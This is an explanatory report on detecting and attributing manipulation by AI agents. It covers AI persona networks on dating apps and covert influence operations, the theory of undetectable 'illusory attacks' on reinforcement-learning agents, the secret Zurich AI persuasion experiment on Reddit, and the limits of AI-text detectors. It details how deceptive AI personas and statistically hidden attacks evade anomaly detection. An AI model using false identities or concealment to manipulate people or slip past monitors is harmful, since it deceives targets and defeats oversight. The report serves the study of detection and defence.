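# Detecting and attributing manipulation and social engineering by AI agents

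## Manipulation by AI agents, and what it means to detect and to attribute it

Manipulation by AI agents is the use of software built on AI models to influence people by deceiving them, pressuring them or hiding who is speaking. It ranges from fraud against one person, such as a fake call from a bank, to political campaigns that use hundreds of invented citizens. Detecting manipulation means noticing that it is happening, and attributing it means tracing it to whoever is responsible. Police forces, computer security teams and propaganda researchers have worked on both tasks for decades. Agents make both harder because one operator can now hold thousands of separate conversations at once and word each one differently.

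### The basic terms

Persuasion is the broadest term. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, a Google DeepMind study (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), uses it for any influence that aims to change what a person believes or does. A woman who shows her brother two years of fuel bills to talk him into a smaller car is persuading him. Her means are fair because he can check the bills and may find them unconvincing.

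Manipulation is influence that bypasses or exploits another person's judgement through deception, false identity or pressure. A car dealer who invents a rival buyer manipulates his customer even if the customer walks out, since, as Akbulut and colleagues point out, the process wrongs the target whether or not a bad outcome follows. The exact boundary is disputed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) opens with ten everyday tactics, including charm, nagging and guilt trips, and philosophers have not agreed on one definition that fits them all.

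Social engineering is manipulation that gets a person to do something harmful to security, such as paying a false invoice, giving away a password or approving a piece of code. The standard example is a caller who claims to work on a bank's fraud desk and asks for the passcode just sent to the customer's phone. The *social engineering* entry in the glossary of NIST, the US standards agency, includes a narrow sense (tricking someone into revealing information) and a wider one that also covers fraud and unauthorised access achieved by gaining a person's trust.

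An influence operation is an organised effort to shape public opinion while hiding who is behind it. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a threat report from the company that makes the Claude models, gives a simple case in which someone opens a hundred social media accounts that appear to belong to ordinary citizens of one country and uses them all to push the same political view for a week.

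An AI agent is a system built on an AI model that takes many steps on its own, using tools such as email, browsers and accounts. If a traveller asks one to arrange a trip, it may compare flights, fill in the forms, pay and send the itinerary. The AI Agent Index, a survey of 30 such products by researchers at MIT and Cambridge, identifies agents by a combination of traits: little human oversight, broad goals that the system breaks into smaller ones, direct action through tools, and an ability to work from loose instructions.

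In this report, the target is the person the manipulation is meant to influence, or an agent acting for that person. The operator runs the agent or the accounts. The sponsor pays for or directs the operation, and may be someone other than the operator.

### What an agent adds to a chatbot

A plain chatbot can improve a fraudster's letter, but the fraudster still has to find an address, send the letter, read the reply and go back for another draft. An agent can do all of that itself. It has tools for sending and receiving messages, has a memory of past conversations with each person, and can adapt to their replies. Many copies can also run at once, so the number of conversations no longer depends on the number of staff.

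Anthropic found these abilities together in a network of more than 20 dating apps, run by a studio in China that advertised the service as fully human. Over two weeks in April 2026, more than 4,700 AI personas talked with at least 25,000 people and produced about 2.36 million messages, or roughly 500 per persona. The personas moved their matches through a fixed sequence of conversational stages. The software around them made up likes and visitors, played recorded "video" when no real person was free, and tracked which users had begun to suspect a bot.

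Memory also lets members of an organisation work without coordinating with one another. In several influence operations, Anthropic found files of doctrine, approved sources and banned words that operators reused across hundreds of sessions, so the people producing the content did not even need to know that the others existed.

*How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025) describes how groups of AI agents could keep lasting identities, pursue a shared aim while varying their tone, adapt in real time and work across platforms, all with very little supervision. It compares them with the 2016 Twitter campaign by Russia's Internet Research Agency, which relied on human labour. One percent of users saw 70% of that campaign's content, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues think AI can remove the limits that cost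 and speed placed on such campaigns.

That is partly a forecast. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026) concludes that the components are emerging but that nobody has yet shown fully autonomous swarms to be in wide use. It also distinguishes swarms from simple botnets and from human staff who use AI to manage many accounts. Several of the influence operations in Anthropic's report fit that last description, with a working newsroom or agency using the model as a sub-editor. Most of the content drew little or no genuine engagement. But Anthropic cut some operations off before they could build an audience, so their small reach is weak evidence about what they would have achieved if left alone.

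### Four questions that come apart

A suspicious account raises four questions: whether the speaker is an AI, whether the exchange is manipulative, whether many accounts are acting together, and who is behind it. Public argument tends to stop at the first, but answering it doesn't settle the others. A few invented cases show how the answers can vary independently.

| Case | Is the speaker an AI? | Is it manipulative? | Do many accounts act as one? | Who is behind it? |
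|---|---|---|---|---|
| A library's assistant introduces itself as an AI and renews a loan | Yes | No | No | The library, openly |
| A man phones a pensioner, claims to be her grandson and asks for bail money | No | Yes | No | Unknown |
| A shop's bot, clearly labelled, warns each customer that stock is running out while the warehouse is full | Yes | Yes | No | The shop, openly |
| Forty volunteers post a charity's appeal, word for word, under their own names | No | No | Yes | The charity, openly |

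A perfect detector of AI speech would flag the library but not the false grandson. The shop's label correctly identifies the speaker but doesn't correct the lie. A filter for copied posts would catch the volunteers, although they have deceived nobody. Coordination is inauthentic when participants pretend to act independently, which the volunteers don't do.

An agent's failure to disclose that it is an AI is also weak evidence of bad intent. The AI Agent Index found that most agents do not, by default, tell users or third parties that they are AI, as reported by Digital Commerce 360 (2026). An agent that doesn't disclose this may be an ordinary commercial product running on its default settings.

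It can be unclear whether a human or an AI is speaking. In the dating network, about one profile in four belonged to a real gig worker, who handled the video calls that the software could not. When these workers chatted, a second AI model proposed three replies and the worker tapped one. The exchange was clearly deceptive either way, because the customers were paying for conversations with people and mostly getting software.

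### Who can see what

Four kinds of observer might notice an operation, and each of them holds different evidence.

The target sees one conversation in full and knows things that no outside system knows, such as whether an invoice is really due, but cannot see other people's conversations. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) suggests that many subtle contacts with seemingly independent agents may influence a person more than contact with one agent would. A target who hears the same advice from five friendly strangers cannot check whether the five are separate.

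The platform is the social network, email service, phone company or app store that carries the contact. It can compare when accounts were opened, where they log in from, when they post and whom they approach. It usually cannot see the planning, and it encounters the operation only once the content is circulating. If the conversation moves to another service, the platform can no longer follow it.

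The model provider, the company that serves the AI model, may see an operation much earlier. Operators use the model to plan the campaign, choose the audience and write the material, and Anthropic says that this often lets it step in before launch. However, it can no longer see the operation once it goes live. The text a provider sees early on may also not reveal the manipulation. In the dating case, the operator's standing instructions to the model read like those for an ordinary role-play service, and neither the deception nor the charging was visible in any single exchange. The studio also gave different jobs to different companies' models, so no single provider saw the whole operation. If an operator runs a freely available model on private machines, no provider can see how it is used.

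Outside investigators include journalists, academics, security firms and police. They work from domain registrations, archived pages, public posts and human sources, and they can combine evidence from several platforms that do not share data. They cannot see private messages, login records or prompts unless a company hands them over or a court compels it to. They can still be the first to find a case. For example, Anthropic began investigating a Russian-run propaganda operation in the Central African Republic after a tip from the investigative project All Eyes on Wagner, whose researchers had independently confirmed the identities of people in the network.

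Whether manipulation can be detected therefore depends on who is observing and what data they have. The same message can look innocent to the person reading it and clearly manipulative to a platform that has seen 300 related accounts open in one afternoon.

### Why most alarms are false

Rarity also makes detection harder for any observer searching through a large volume of ordinary activity. When the base rate (the share of all cases that are of the kind the observer is looking for) is very low, even an excellent detector's alarms are usually false.

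Suppose that a platform carries 1,000,000 messages and that 100 of them are manipulative. Its detector catches 99% of the manipulative messages. It also wrongly flags 1% of the others, which is its false positive rate. The detector finds 99 of the 100. Of the 999,900 innocent messages it flags 9,999. The moderators now have 10,098 alarms in front of them, and 99 are right, slightly less than 1%. Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the same result:

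share of alarms that are right = (0.0001 × 0.99) / (0.0001 × 0.99 + 0.9999 × 0.01) ≈ 0.0098

*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) works through a medical test with the same ratios, then applies the reasoning to computer break-ins. Its hypothetical example is a small office network that produces 1,000,000 log records a day, including ten records from each of two intrusions. Even if the alarm system missed nothing, its false alarm rate would have to fall to about 1 in 100,000 before two-thirds of its alarms were genuine. At that rate, missing 30% of intrusions would lower the genuine share only to 58%, so the limit on performance is the false alarm rate.

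The same is true of the message example. A detector that caught all 100 manipulative messages would be right in only 100 of its 10,099 alarms, which is no real improvement. Cutting the false positive rate from 1% to 0.01%, while still catching 99 of the messages, would leave about 100 false alarms, so about half of all alarms would be false. Axelsson took studies of control rooms in power stations, mills and ships to suggest that most operators lose faith in a device at that point, but he had no experiments from computer security.

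A weak alarm can still be useful. In the example, a flag raises the chance that a message is manipulative about a hundredfold, from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 102, and only one manipulative message remains among the 989,902 that the detector let through. That can justify a minor step, such as a warning or a second check, but not closing the 10,098 flagged accounts.

The base rate also depends on the setting. If users report 1,000 messages and 100 of them are manipulative, the same detector raises 108 alarms, of which 99 are correct. In the dating apps, where three in four profiles were AI personas, a user who suspected a bot was probably right without any detector. Nobody knows the base rate for the open internet, because counting manipulative messages requires recognising them reliably, and it is doubtful that anyone can. The 99% accuracy may also not hold in use, because it was measured on test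 messages, and operators who learn what gets flagged will write different ones.

### Detection and attribution

Once manipulation is detected, a bank can hold a payment, a platform can limit an account, and a target can hang up, all without knowing who is responsible. Attribution makes sanctions possible, such as prosecution, a lawsuit, a public accusation or a diplomatic penalty, and these can deter further manipulation. Hammond and colleagues observe that trust among many parties depends on being able to detect hostile acts and then avoid or punish those who commit them. Of these two responses, only punishment requires knowing who was responsible.

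Identifying who is behind a scheme matters because it makes penalties possible. A fraudster who expects to gain $10,000 from a scheme, and to lose $100,000 if caught, profits on average whenever the chance of being caught is below 10%. Blocking individual messages lowers the gain, but if nobody ever identifies the fraudster, the size of the penalty is irrelevant and the next attempt costs little. Account bans have this weakness. After Anthropic closed the accounts behind one service that resold covert access to its models, the operator was back within days.

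Attribution can also be partial, because it has several levels, from the model and the account up to whoever paid. Anthropic traced about 70 invented news sites and more than 250 commenting accounts on X to LKM Company, a digital advertising agency in France. Some of the material pointed to one or more customers with a stake in the conflict between the Democratic Republic of Congo and Rwanda, but Anthropic could not confirm who they were. It had found the operator but not the sponsor, who could still hire another agency.

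AI weakens some clues that investigators used to rely on. Skilled work once suggested a well-funded group, often a state, but Anthropic's investigators say that sophistication is no longer a reliable signal of who is responsible for a computer intrusion. Hammond and colleagues add that responsibility is inherently hard to assign in loose networks of different agents, and that weak authentication makes it easier to stage false flags, which are acts arranged so that investigators blame someone else. Accusing someone may require much stronger evidence than holding a payment overnight, because a mistaken attribution can put an innocent person on trial or set one government against another, while a mistaken detection may delay an honest message.

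## When an attack is statistically undetectable

The base-rate example assumed a detector that catches 99% of manipulative messages. Nobody can build such a detector if manipulative messages are too similar to ordinary ones, and statistical theory gives the exact limit. In 2022 a group at Oxford used this mathematics to design attacks on software agents that no test of the agents' observations can reveal. They also suggested that attackers could learn to deceive people in the same way. The mathematics is sound, but applying it to people requires several assumptions, which fit some kinds of fraud well and others badly.

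### Detection as a choice between two hypotheses

Suppose that a clerk in an accounts office can tell three types of payment request apart, with these invented frequencies:

| Type of request | Share of honest requests | Share of fraudulent requests | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 90% | 20% | 0.22 |
| Urgent | 9% | 30% | 3.3 |
| Urgent, with new bank details | 1% | 50% | 50 |

The likelihood ratio is the share of fraudulent requests with given features divided by the share of honest requests with the same features. The clerk must decide whether each request is honest or fraudulent, and she can err by stopping an honest request (a false alarm) or letting a fraudulent one through (a miss). If she stops only urgent requests with new bank details, she stops 1% of the honest requests and misses half of the fraud. If she stops everything urgent, her false alarms rise to 10% and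 her misses fall to 20%.

The Neyman-Pearson lemma (1933) shows that the best possible rule is to flag cases in order of likelihood ratio, highest first, until false alarms reach the highest rate you can accept. No other rule with the same false alarm rate misses fewer attacks. A clerk who can accept only 1% false alarms will therefore miss half of the fraud. Better software would not help her without new information, such as the name of the new account's owner.

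Total variation distance is the largest possible difference, under any rule, between the share of fraudulent requests stopped and the share of honest ones stopped. The clerk's best rule is to stop every urgent request, which stops 80% of fraudulent requests and 10% of honest ones, so the distance is 0.7. A detector's false alarm rate and miss rate add up to at least 1 minus this distance, which is 0.3 for the clerk. The same bound applies to detectors of AI-written text.

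KL divergence measures average evidence. If P is the distribution of ordinary observations and Q the distribution under attack, then

KL(P ‖ Q) = sum over all x of P(x) × log(P(x) / Q(x))

The logarithm is the evidence that observation x gives for P over Q, and the sum averages it over ordinary observations. Evidence from independent observations adds up, so a difference too small to notice in one message may be obvious after a thousand. With the false alarm rate held fixed, the best test's chance of missing an attack shrinks roughly as e^(−n × KL) after n independent observations. The total variation distance cannot exceed √(KL / 2). A KL divergence of 0.02 therefore limits it to 0.1, and a detector with a 1% false alarm rate can then catch at most 11% of attacks.

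When the KL divergence is zero, the two distributions are identical and every likelihood ratio is 1. A detector that flags 3% of ordinary cases will also flag 3% of attacks. For any detector, the false positive rate and the miss rate add up to 1. The observer can only guess, and collecting more observations of the same kind doesn't help.

### Illusory attacks

Franzmeyer, McAleer and colleagues asked in *Illusory Attacks* (2022; revised version presented at ICLR 2024) how much damage an attacker could do while leaving this little evidence. They studied agents trained by reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error to maximize a numerical reward.

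In this setting, an adversary sits between an agent, called the victim, and the world. The adversary replaces the victim's observations with false ones, and the victim acts on them in the real world. Attackers have done this outside the laboratory by feeding recorded footage to surveillance cameras, and the Stuxnet malware did it to an industrial control panel.

Earlier researchers capped how much the adversary could change each observation, on the theory that small changes go unnoticed. But a series of small changes can still look wrong. In CartPole, a simulated task in which the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, the cart seemed to jump sideways in ways that the physics does not allow. A victim that notices this can shut down or raise an alarm. Franzmeyer and colleagues therefore put a limit on the evidence itself:

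minimise the victim's expected total reward, subject to KL(P₀ ‖ Pν) ≤ ε

P₀ is the distribution of everything the victim sees and does over a whole run without an attacker, and Pν is the corresponding distribution with one. The number ε is the most evidence the attacker is willing to leave. Because this limit applies to whole runs, the false observations have to be consistent over time.

If ε is 0, the result is a perfect illusory attack. To the victim, its actions seem to have their usual effects, while the real pole falls over. Nobody who has only the victim's observations can do better than guess whether an attack is happening. However, some environments provably allow no such attack. Where one exists, it may do little damage, since the definition requires only that the observations be false and statistically normal.

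### What hiding costs the attacker

Their simplest example lasts one step. The world starts in one of two states, which can be called A and B, with probabilities 1/3 and 2/3. The victim looks at the state and chooses an action. Its average reward is 1 without an attack, 0 under an ordinary attack and 1/6 under a perfect illusory attack. These figures fit together if the right action earns 2 in state A and 1/2 in state B, and the wrong action earns nothing:

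1/3 × 2 + 2/3 × 1/2 = 1

The ordinary attacker always shows the wrong state, so the victim always chooses wrongly. But the victim then sees A two-thirds of the time instead of one-third. Each A doubles the odds that an attack is under way, and each B halves them. Since A appears twice as often as B, the odds double about once every three rounds on average. After 20 rounds, they have typically grown about 100-fold.

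The perfect attacker has to show A exactly one-third of the time. When the true state is A, where the larger reward is at stake, the attacker always shows B. When the true state is B, the attacker shows A half the time and has to tell the truth the other half. The victim is right only in that last case, which has a probability of 1/3 and gives a reward of 1/2, so the victim's average reward is 1/6.

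An attacker can also choose something in between. The third row below shows one who lets A appear half of the time.

| Attack | Victim's average reward | How often it sees A | Total variation distance | KL divergence | Rounds until the evidence is about 100 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1/3 | 0 | 0 | – |
| Perfect illusory | 1/6 | 1/3 | 0 | 0 | Never |
| Partly hidden | 1/12 | 1/2 | 1/6 | 0.06 | About 80 |
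| Ordinary | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0.23 | About 20 |

When this attacker hides completely, it does one-sixth less damage than an unrestricted attacker. As Franzmeyer and colleagues raised ε in this environment, the attack did more damage until it matched the unrestricted one.

The concealment depends on the victim not observing its reward after deployment, which is a standard assumption in this field. If the victim could observe it, a drop in reward per round from 1 to 1/6 would reveal that something was wrong.

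### The experiments

Franzmeyer and colleagues then tested attacks on four standard simulated tasks: CartPole, Pendulum (swinging a pendulum upright), and HalfCheetah and Hopper (making a jointed body run or hop). They built perfect illusory attacks by hand and used a learning algorithm to find others under a looser limit. The victim had an anomaly detector trained on clean runs and tuned to flag about 3% of them. Each result comes from 200 runs for each of five random seeds. The table gives the share of runs flagged, then the victim's average reward.

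| Task | No attack | Ordinary attack | Learned illusory attack | Perfect illusory attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 3.2%; −189 | 100%; −1,387 | 3.6%; −980 | 3.0%; −1,205 |
| CartPole | 3.2%; 500 | 100%; 9 | 3.7%; 11 | 3.1%; 30 |
| HalfCheetah | 3.1%; 2,595 | 100%; −1,644 | 0%; −241 | 2.9%; 6 |
| Hopper | 2.8%; 958 | 95.6%; −762 | 1.6%; −261 | 3.1%; 679 |

The ordinary attack here is SA-MDP, a leading earlier method. SA-MDP and the learned illusory attack had the same cap on the size of changes, while the perfect attack had no cap.

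The detector flagged the perfect attacks about as often as clean runs, as the theory requires. Hiding reduced the damage by very different amounts. In CartPole the learned illusory attack did nearly all the damage of the ordinary one, and in the other tasks roughly two-thirds. In Hopper the perfect attack reduced the victim's score by only 279 points, compared with 1,720 for the ordinary attack. An ordinary attack remained detectable even when made gentler. Under a tighter cap, another earlier method lowered the CartPole reward only from 500 to 485, and the detector still flagged 87% of the runs.

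The learned attacks are not guaranteed to be undetectable. The researchers could estimate the KL divergence only roughly, and they set the limit on it to suit the detector they used in the test, so a different detector might do better. In HalfCheetah, for example, the detector flagged 3.1% of clean runs but none of the attacked ones. If runs are independent, a clean system would go 100 runs without a false alarm only about 4% of the time, so a defender who saw no alarms in 100 runs would have reason to be suspicious. One version of the paper uses attacks that match only the step-to-step behaviour of the environment, and it acknowledges that a detector looking for longer patterns could in principle catch them.

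In a small human study, ten graduate students watched introductory videos of CartPole and Pendulum, then judged whether each of 42 short clips showed the same system as the introduction. They marked 81% of the SA-MDP clips and 83% of the clips from the other earlier method as different, compared with 32% of the learned illusory clips and 34% of the clean clips. The researchers could not reject the hypothesis that people flag illusory and clean clips equally often.

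That does not show that people cannot tell them apart, because with at most 120 judgements of each kind, the study could easily have missed a real difference of ten percentage points. The CartPole clips were only ten frames long, and nobody had warned the participants about attacks. Even for ordinary attacks, their judgements were poor evidence. They were only about 2.4 times as likely to flag an SA-MDP clip as a clean one, so a flag would mean little where attacks are rare.

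Later researchers have adopted the idea more often than they have tested it. Hammond and colleagues list illusory attacks among undetectable threats to groups of AI agents, but this is not independent confirmation, because two of them also co-wrote *Illusory Attacks*. *CIVA* (2026), which concerns attacks on agents that act on images, includes an "illusory" attack for comparison. This version replaces KL divergence with a measure of how closely the altered image resembles the one a model would predict. Its results do not test the original guarantee, because two images can look alike and still be statistically distinguishable.

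### From simulated agents to people

Franzmeyer and colleagues suggest in passing that attackers could likewise learn forms of social engineering that are undetectable. For the theorem to apply to a person, four things would have to be true:

1. The attacker knows what ordinary messages look like to this target, including how the supposed sender would answer questions.
2. A harmful request can pass as one of those ordinary messages.
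3. The target learns about the matter only through channels that the attacker controls.
4. The attacker can practise until the deception fits.

In the experiments, the attacker knew exactly how the environment behaved. *Fundamental Limits of Man-in-the-Middle Attack Detection in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Rani and Franceschetti, 2026) studies an attacker who has to learn this by eavesdropping. The attacker first watches a control system, then feeds its controller false readings. The controller has learned roughly how much reward to expect from each action in each state. If the readings are genuine, its results should match these expectations on average, so a persistent gap suggests an attack.

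They prove that this detector guarantees detection without false alarms, given enough data, exactly when

Φ > 2(1 + γ)ε̄

Φ is the smallest gap produced by the attacker's mistakes about the system, ε̄ is an upper bound on the controller's own error (unrelated to the ε of illusory attacks), and γ is the weight the controller gives to future rewards. In other words, the defender has to know the system better than the attacker does. They also prove that, for any detector, the defender's learning time must grow in proportion to the attacker's. In simulations of a random walk with 11 positions, with 1,000 trials for each combination of learning times, a straight line separated the combinations where detection usually worked from those where it usually failed. Attacking only occasionally helps the attacker, because interfering a tenth of the time reduces the average gap to a tenth.

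People often know things that a stranger impersonating their colleague by email may not, such as what the two colleagues discussed at lunch. But a criminal who has been reading the colleague's mailbox for six months may know the colleague's tone, projects and usual day for invoices, and an agent with a long memory can use all of it. Even then, an email provider that can see where the sender logged in may detect an impersonation that the target cannot, because extra data can never make two distributions harder to tell apart.

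Whether a harmful request can pass as ordinary depends on how often honest people make the same request. Suppose a company receives 1,000 invoices a year, five of them with new bank details. A fraudster who adds a sixth changes the distribution. To leave no statistical trace, he would have to intercept the five genuine changes and substitute his own account number. If an invoice averages $8,000, that limits him to $40,000 a year from a company that pays out $8 million. *A Novel Bifurcation Method for Observation Perturbation Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) reports the same trade-off for attacks on software in a power system. A tightly limited attack passed a statistical test, but the limits reduced the damage, and the altered observations could still show up in the aggregate over time.

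Fraud is harder to detect when the approvals it relies on are routine. A developer who approves 30 code changes a week will not be surprised by one more, and a request can read normally even when the code is harmful. Similarly, in a perfect illusory attack, nothing in the observations is unusual, and they are harmful only because they don't match the facts.

The assumption about channels is usually the weakest. Franzmeyer and colleagues tested "reality feedback", which is observations that the adversary cannot alter. In CartPole, victims trained to expect attacks did much better with one such reading, and a true view of the pole helped more than a true view of the cart. Similarly, a clerk can check a request by phoning the supplier on a number she already has. She will probably also discover the fraud when the real supplier asks why it hasn't been paid, whereas the simulated victims never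 saw their reward. The assumption is more realistic for an isolated person whose only confidant is the fraudster, or for an AI agent that reads only an inbox. An operator with several personas can also fake some other channels by having one persona vouch for another.

It is harder for an attacker to practise on people. The learned attacks took four million simulated steps against a victim whose behaviour never changed, but people become wary after a failed attempt and warn one another. Still, large operators can gather a lot of feedback. The dating network's record of which users had begun to suspect a bot is the kind of feedback an attacker would need to learn concealment, although Anthropic did not report that the studio used it for training.

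Few real frauds are likely to meet all four conditions. A fraudster who has taken over a supplier's mailbox comes much closer than a cold caller who claims to be from the bank. But most fraudsters don't need perfect concealment, because fraud is rare. If one request in 10,000 is fraudulent, even the most suspicious type of request the clerk sees is honest about 199 times out of 200. A fraudster who needs only one payment can therefore leave a good deal of evidence and still seem more likely than not to be an honest supplier.

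### Resisting an attack without detecting it

A victim that cannot detect an attack may still be able to limit the damage. In the one-step example, it could ignore its observations and always choose the action that suits state A. It would then earn 2/3 on average, whether or not it was attacked. If it trusted its observations instead, it would earn 1 when there was no attack but only 1/6 on average against a perfect illusory attacker. If the probability of an attack is q, trusting the observations earns 1 − 5q/6 on average, so ignoring them is better only when q is above 40%.

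A victim that knew the attacker's exact method could do better still. On seeing A it would know that the true state was B, and on seeing B it would guess A, for an average of 5/6. The attacker would then have a reason to change methods. *Provably Invincible Adversarial Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Systems* (2025) criticises many existing attacks because they assume a victim that does not know attacks exist, and may fail against one that does. The victims in the illusory attack experiments did have a detector, but their behaviour stayed fixed while the attacker trained against them. Franzmeyer and colleagues leave to future research the case in which both sides adapt.

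General-purpose hardening helped only a little in Hammond and colleagues' tests. Against large ordinary attacks, one method improved the victim's performance by 15% on average and another by 8%. They propose looking for conditions that would limit how much harm an adversary can do while undetected. In an accounts office, one such condition is a rule that someone must phone the supplier before changing its bank details. If the office receives five such requests a year and one is false, the rule requires five phone calls a year, and the clerk does not have to work out which request is false.

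## Telling whether a message comes from an AI

Most people cannot tell from a conversation whether an AI is writing the messages. Software is much better at detecting ordinary AI text, and EU law now requires AI companies to mark what their models write. Neither helps much against an operator who sends short messages from a model that doesn't mark its text.

### The Zurich experiment on Reddit

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly ran AI accounts on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum with almost four million members where people post opinions and invite others to argue against them. Posters award a "delta" to those whose replies they find convincing. The AI accounts posted 1,783 comments and received 137 deltas, according to The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash*.

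The researchers described their method in an unsigned draft, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025). Their software skipped posts that required knowledge of events after 2023 and assigned each of the rest at random to one of three conditions. In the generic condition, the AI models received only the post. In the personalised condition, they also received another model's guesses at the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics, based on the poster's last 100 posts and comments. The "community aligned" condition used a version of GPT-4o the researchers had trained further on old comments that won deltas.

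For each post, the software drafted 16 replies, and a model judged them in a knockout tournament to pick the best. An account posted the winner after a random delay of 10 minutes to three hours. A researcher reviewed every comment for harmful content.

| Condition | Share of comments that won a delta | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Personalised | 18% | 13–25% |
| Generic | 17% | 12–23% |
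| Community aligned | 9% | 5–14% |
| Human commenters | 3% | 2–3% |

The comments personalised to the poster did better than 99% of the forum's frequent commenters, but barely better than the generic comments. The figures cover only 478 of the 1,061 posts that received a comment, because the researchers left out posts that later disappeared. A delta shows only that someone acknowledged a good argument, not that the new opinion lasted.

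The experiment also didn't separate the effect of good arguments from the effect of false biographies. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* documented one account that claimed to be a male survivor of statutory rape and another that claimed to work at a domestic violence shelter. Users may have awarded some of those deltas because they believed a false biography.

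### What users saw and what Reddit saw

According to the draft, users "never raised concerns that AI might have generated the comments". Nobody asked the users, so this is weaker than a finding that they could not tell. Each poster saw a fluent reply from a stranger and had no reason to examine it. Someone who suspected a bot could have stopped replying without saying why, and the forum's rules forbid members from accusing each other of arguing in bad faith.

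Reddit's automated spam filters eventually shadowbanned 21 of the 34 accounts, hiding their posts from other people without telling the accounts' owners, according to Administrata's *Researchers secretly ran a massive unauthorized AI persuasion experiment on Reddit users*. The filters presumably used account, login and timing data that the platform holds but users can't see. Users also couldn't see any comments posted after a shadowban, so their silence about those comments isn't evidence that they mistook them for human writing.

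The filters were designed to catch spam, though, and Reddit stopped most of the accounts without knowing what they were. Reddit's chief lawyer, Ben Lee, said that the company learned of the experiment only afterwards, according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*. The forum's volunteer moderators learned of it from the researchers, after the data collection had ended. It is also hard to judge how good 21 out of 34 is without knowing how many honest new accounts the same filters hide.

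The researchers withdrew the results because of the ethics of the experiment, and nobody had shown the numbers to be wrong. The university's ethics committee had advised them to justify their approach better, inform participants as far as possible and follow the platform's rules, but its advice was not binding. The forum banned undisclosed bots, and the researchers' instructions to the profiling model falsely stated that the users had given informed consent. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reported the researchers' defence that the subject was important enough to justify breaking the rules. After the moderators filed a complaint and Reddit threatened legal action, the researchers decided not to publish, so other scientists never had the chance to check the analysis in the usual way.

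### Tests in which people know they are looking for AI

In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen ran a controlled test in which each participant chatted for five minutes with a person and an AI at the same time, then chose which one was human. When the researchers told GPT-4.5 to adopt a humanlike persona, participants chose it 73% of the time. Guessing would have given 50%, so participants were noticing a real difference but misinterpreting it. Without the persona, they chose GPT-4.5 only 36% of the time. Much of what makes an AI recognizable is therefore its default manner, which a short instruction can change.

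Practice with AI writing tools helps people recognize AI-generated text when they have a whole article to read. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust detectors of AI-generated text*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) gave 300 articles to five frequent users, whose majority vote misclassified one article. These readers knew that some of the articles came from AI and could take their time. Someone answering a friendly message on a phone has only a few dozen words to judge and no warning that AI may have written them.

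Voices are hard to judge too. *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (Barrington, Cooper and Farid, 2025) found that listeners correctly identified AI voices as AI only about 60% of the time. Listeners also judged a cloned voice and the real one to be the same person about 80% of the time. The second figure matters more when a pensioner gets a call from a "grandson" asking for bail money, because she is listening for whether the caller sounds like her grandson, not whether the voice is AI.

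The listeners heard recordings and could not ask questions. In a live call, the pensioner could ask about last Sunday's lunch, but she may not think to if the caller sounds frightened. Newer models have since replaced all those tested, so the results probably overstate how well people would do now. Live video may still be harder to fake, since the dating network described earlier was using paid workers for video calls as recently as April 2026.

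### The limit on software detectors

A software detector gives each message a score, with higher scores for messages that look more AI-written. AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how well the scores separate AI messages from human ones. It is the probability that a randomly chosen AI message scores higher than a randomly chosen human one. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1, and random guessing gives 0.5.

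Sadasivan and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, proved a limit that depends only on the total variation distance (TV) between AI messages and human ones:

AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

The curve plots the share of AI messages that a detector catches against the share of human messages it wrongly flags. By the definition of TV, a detector that flags a share x of human messages can catch at most a share x + TV of the AI messages, up to all of them. The right-hand side of the formula is the area under a curve that reaches this limit at every x, so no detector can have a larger area.

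If the total variation distance (TV) between AI and human messages is 0.1, a detector's AUROC is at most 0.5 + 0.1 − 0.005 = 0.595. The best possible detector would then rank a random AI message above a random human one about six times in ten. Sadasivan and colleagues argued that TV will shrink as models get better at imitating people, making any detector unreliable.

Chakraborty and colleagues (2023) replied in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* that an observer often has more than one message. For n independent messages, all from AI or all from people, the distance between the two possibilities is at least

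1 − exp(−n · TV² / 2)

If the total variation distance (TV) is 0.1 for one message, it is at least 1 − e⁻⁵, or 0.993, for 1,000 messages, and the best detector would make almost no mistakes. The two results are compatible, since one is about a single message and the other about a collection. The number of messages needed for the same guarantee grows with the inverse square of the TV for one message, so if better imitation cuts that TV tenfold, to 0.01, the observer needs 100 times as many messages, or 100,000.

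The reply depends on two assumptions that often fail in practice. The first is that the messages are independent. A thousand messages about the same flat for rent repeat the same facts and phrases, so they contain less evidence than a thousand unrelated messages. The second is that the observer knows which messages share a source. The Zurich accounts averaged about 52 comments each. If TV was 0.1 for each comment and the comments were independent, the formula guarantees a distance of at least 0.23 for a single account and more than 0.999 for all 1,783 comments together. But combining the comments would first require linking the 34 accounts, which is a separate problem.

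Mixing human and AI writing in one account also increases the number of messages an observer needs to detect the AI. If AI writes only one message in ten, the average message is a tenth as distinctive, so the observer again needs about 100 times as many messages.

### How well detectors work now

Current detectors score far above 0.595 on ordinary AI text. Pangram, a commercial detector, produces almost no false positives or false negatives across genres, lengths and AI models. It remains accurate on passages of fewer than 50 words and on text from "humanizer" tools, which reword AI output to disguise it. GPTZero and OriginalityAI, also commercial, are less consistent on these harder cases, although they outperform RoBERTa, a free detector. Of the four, only Pangram can keep its false positive rate at or below 0.5% without losing accuracy.

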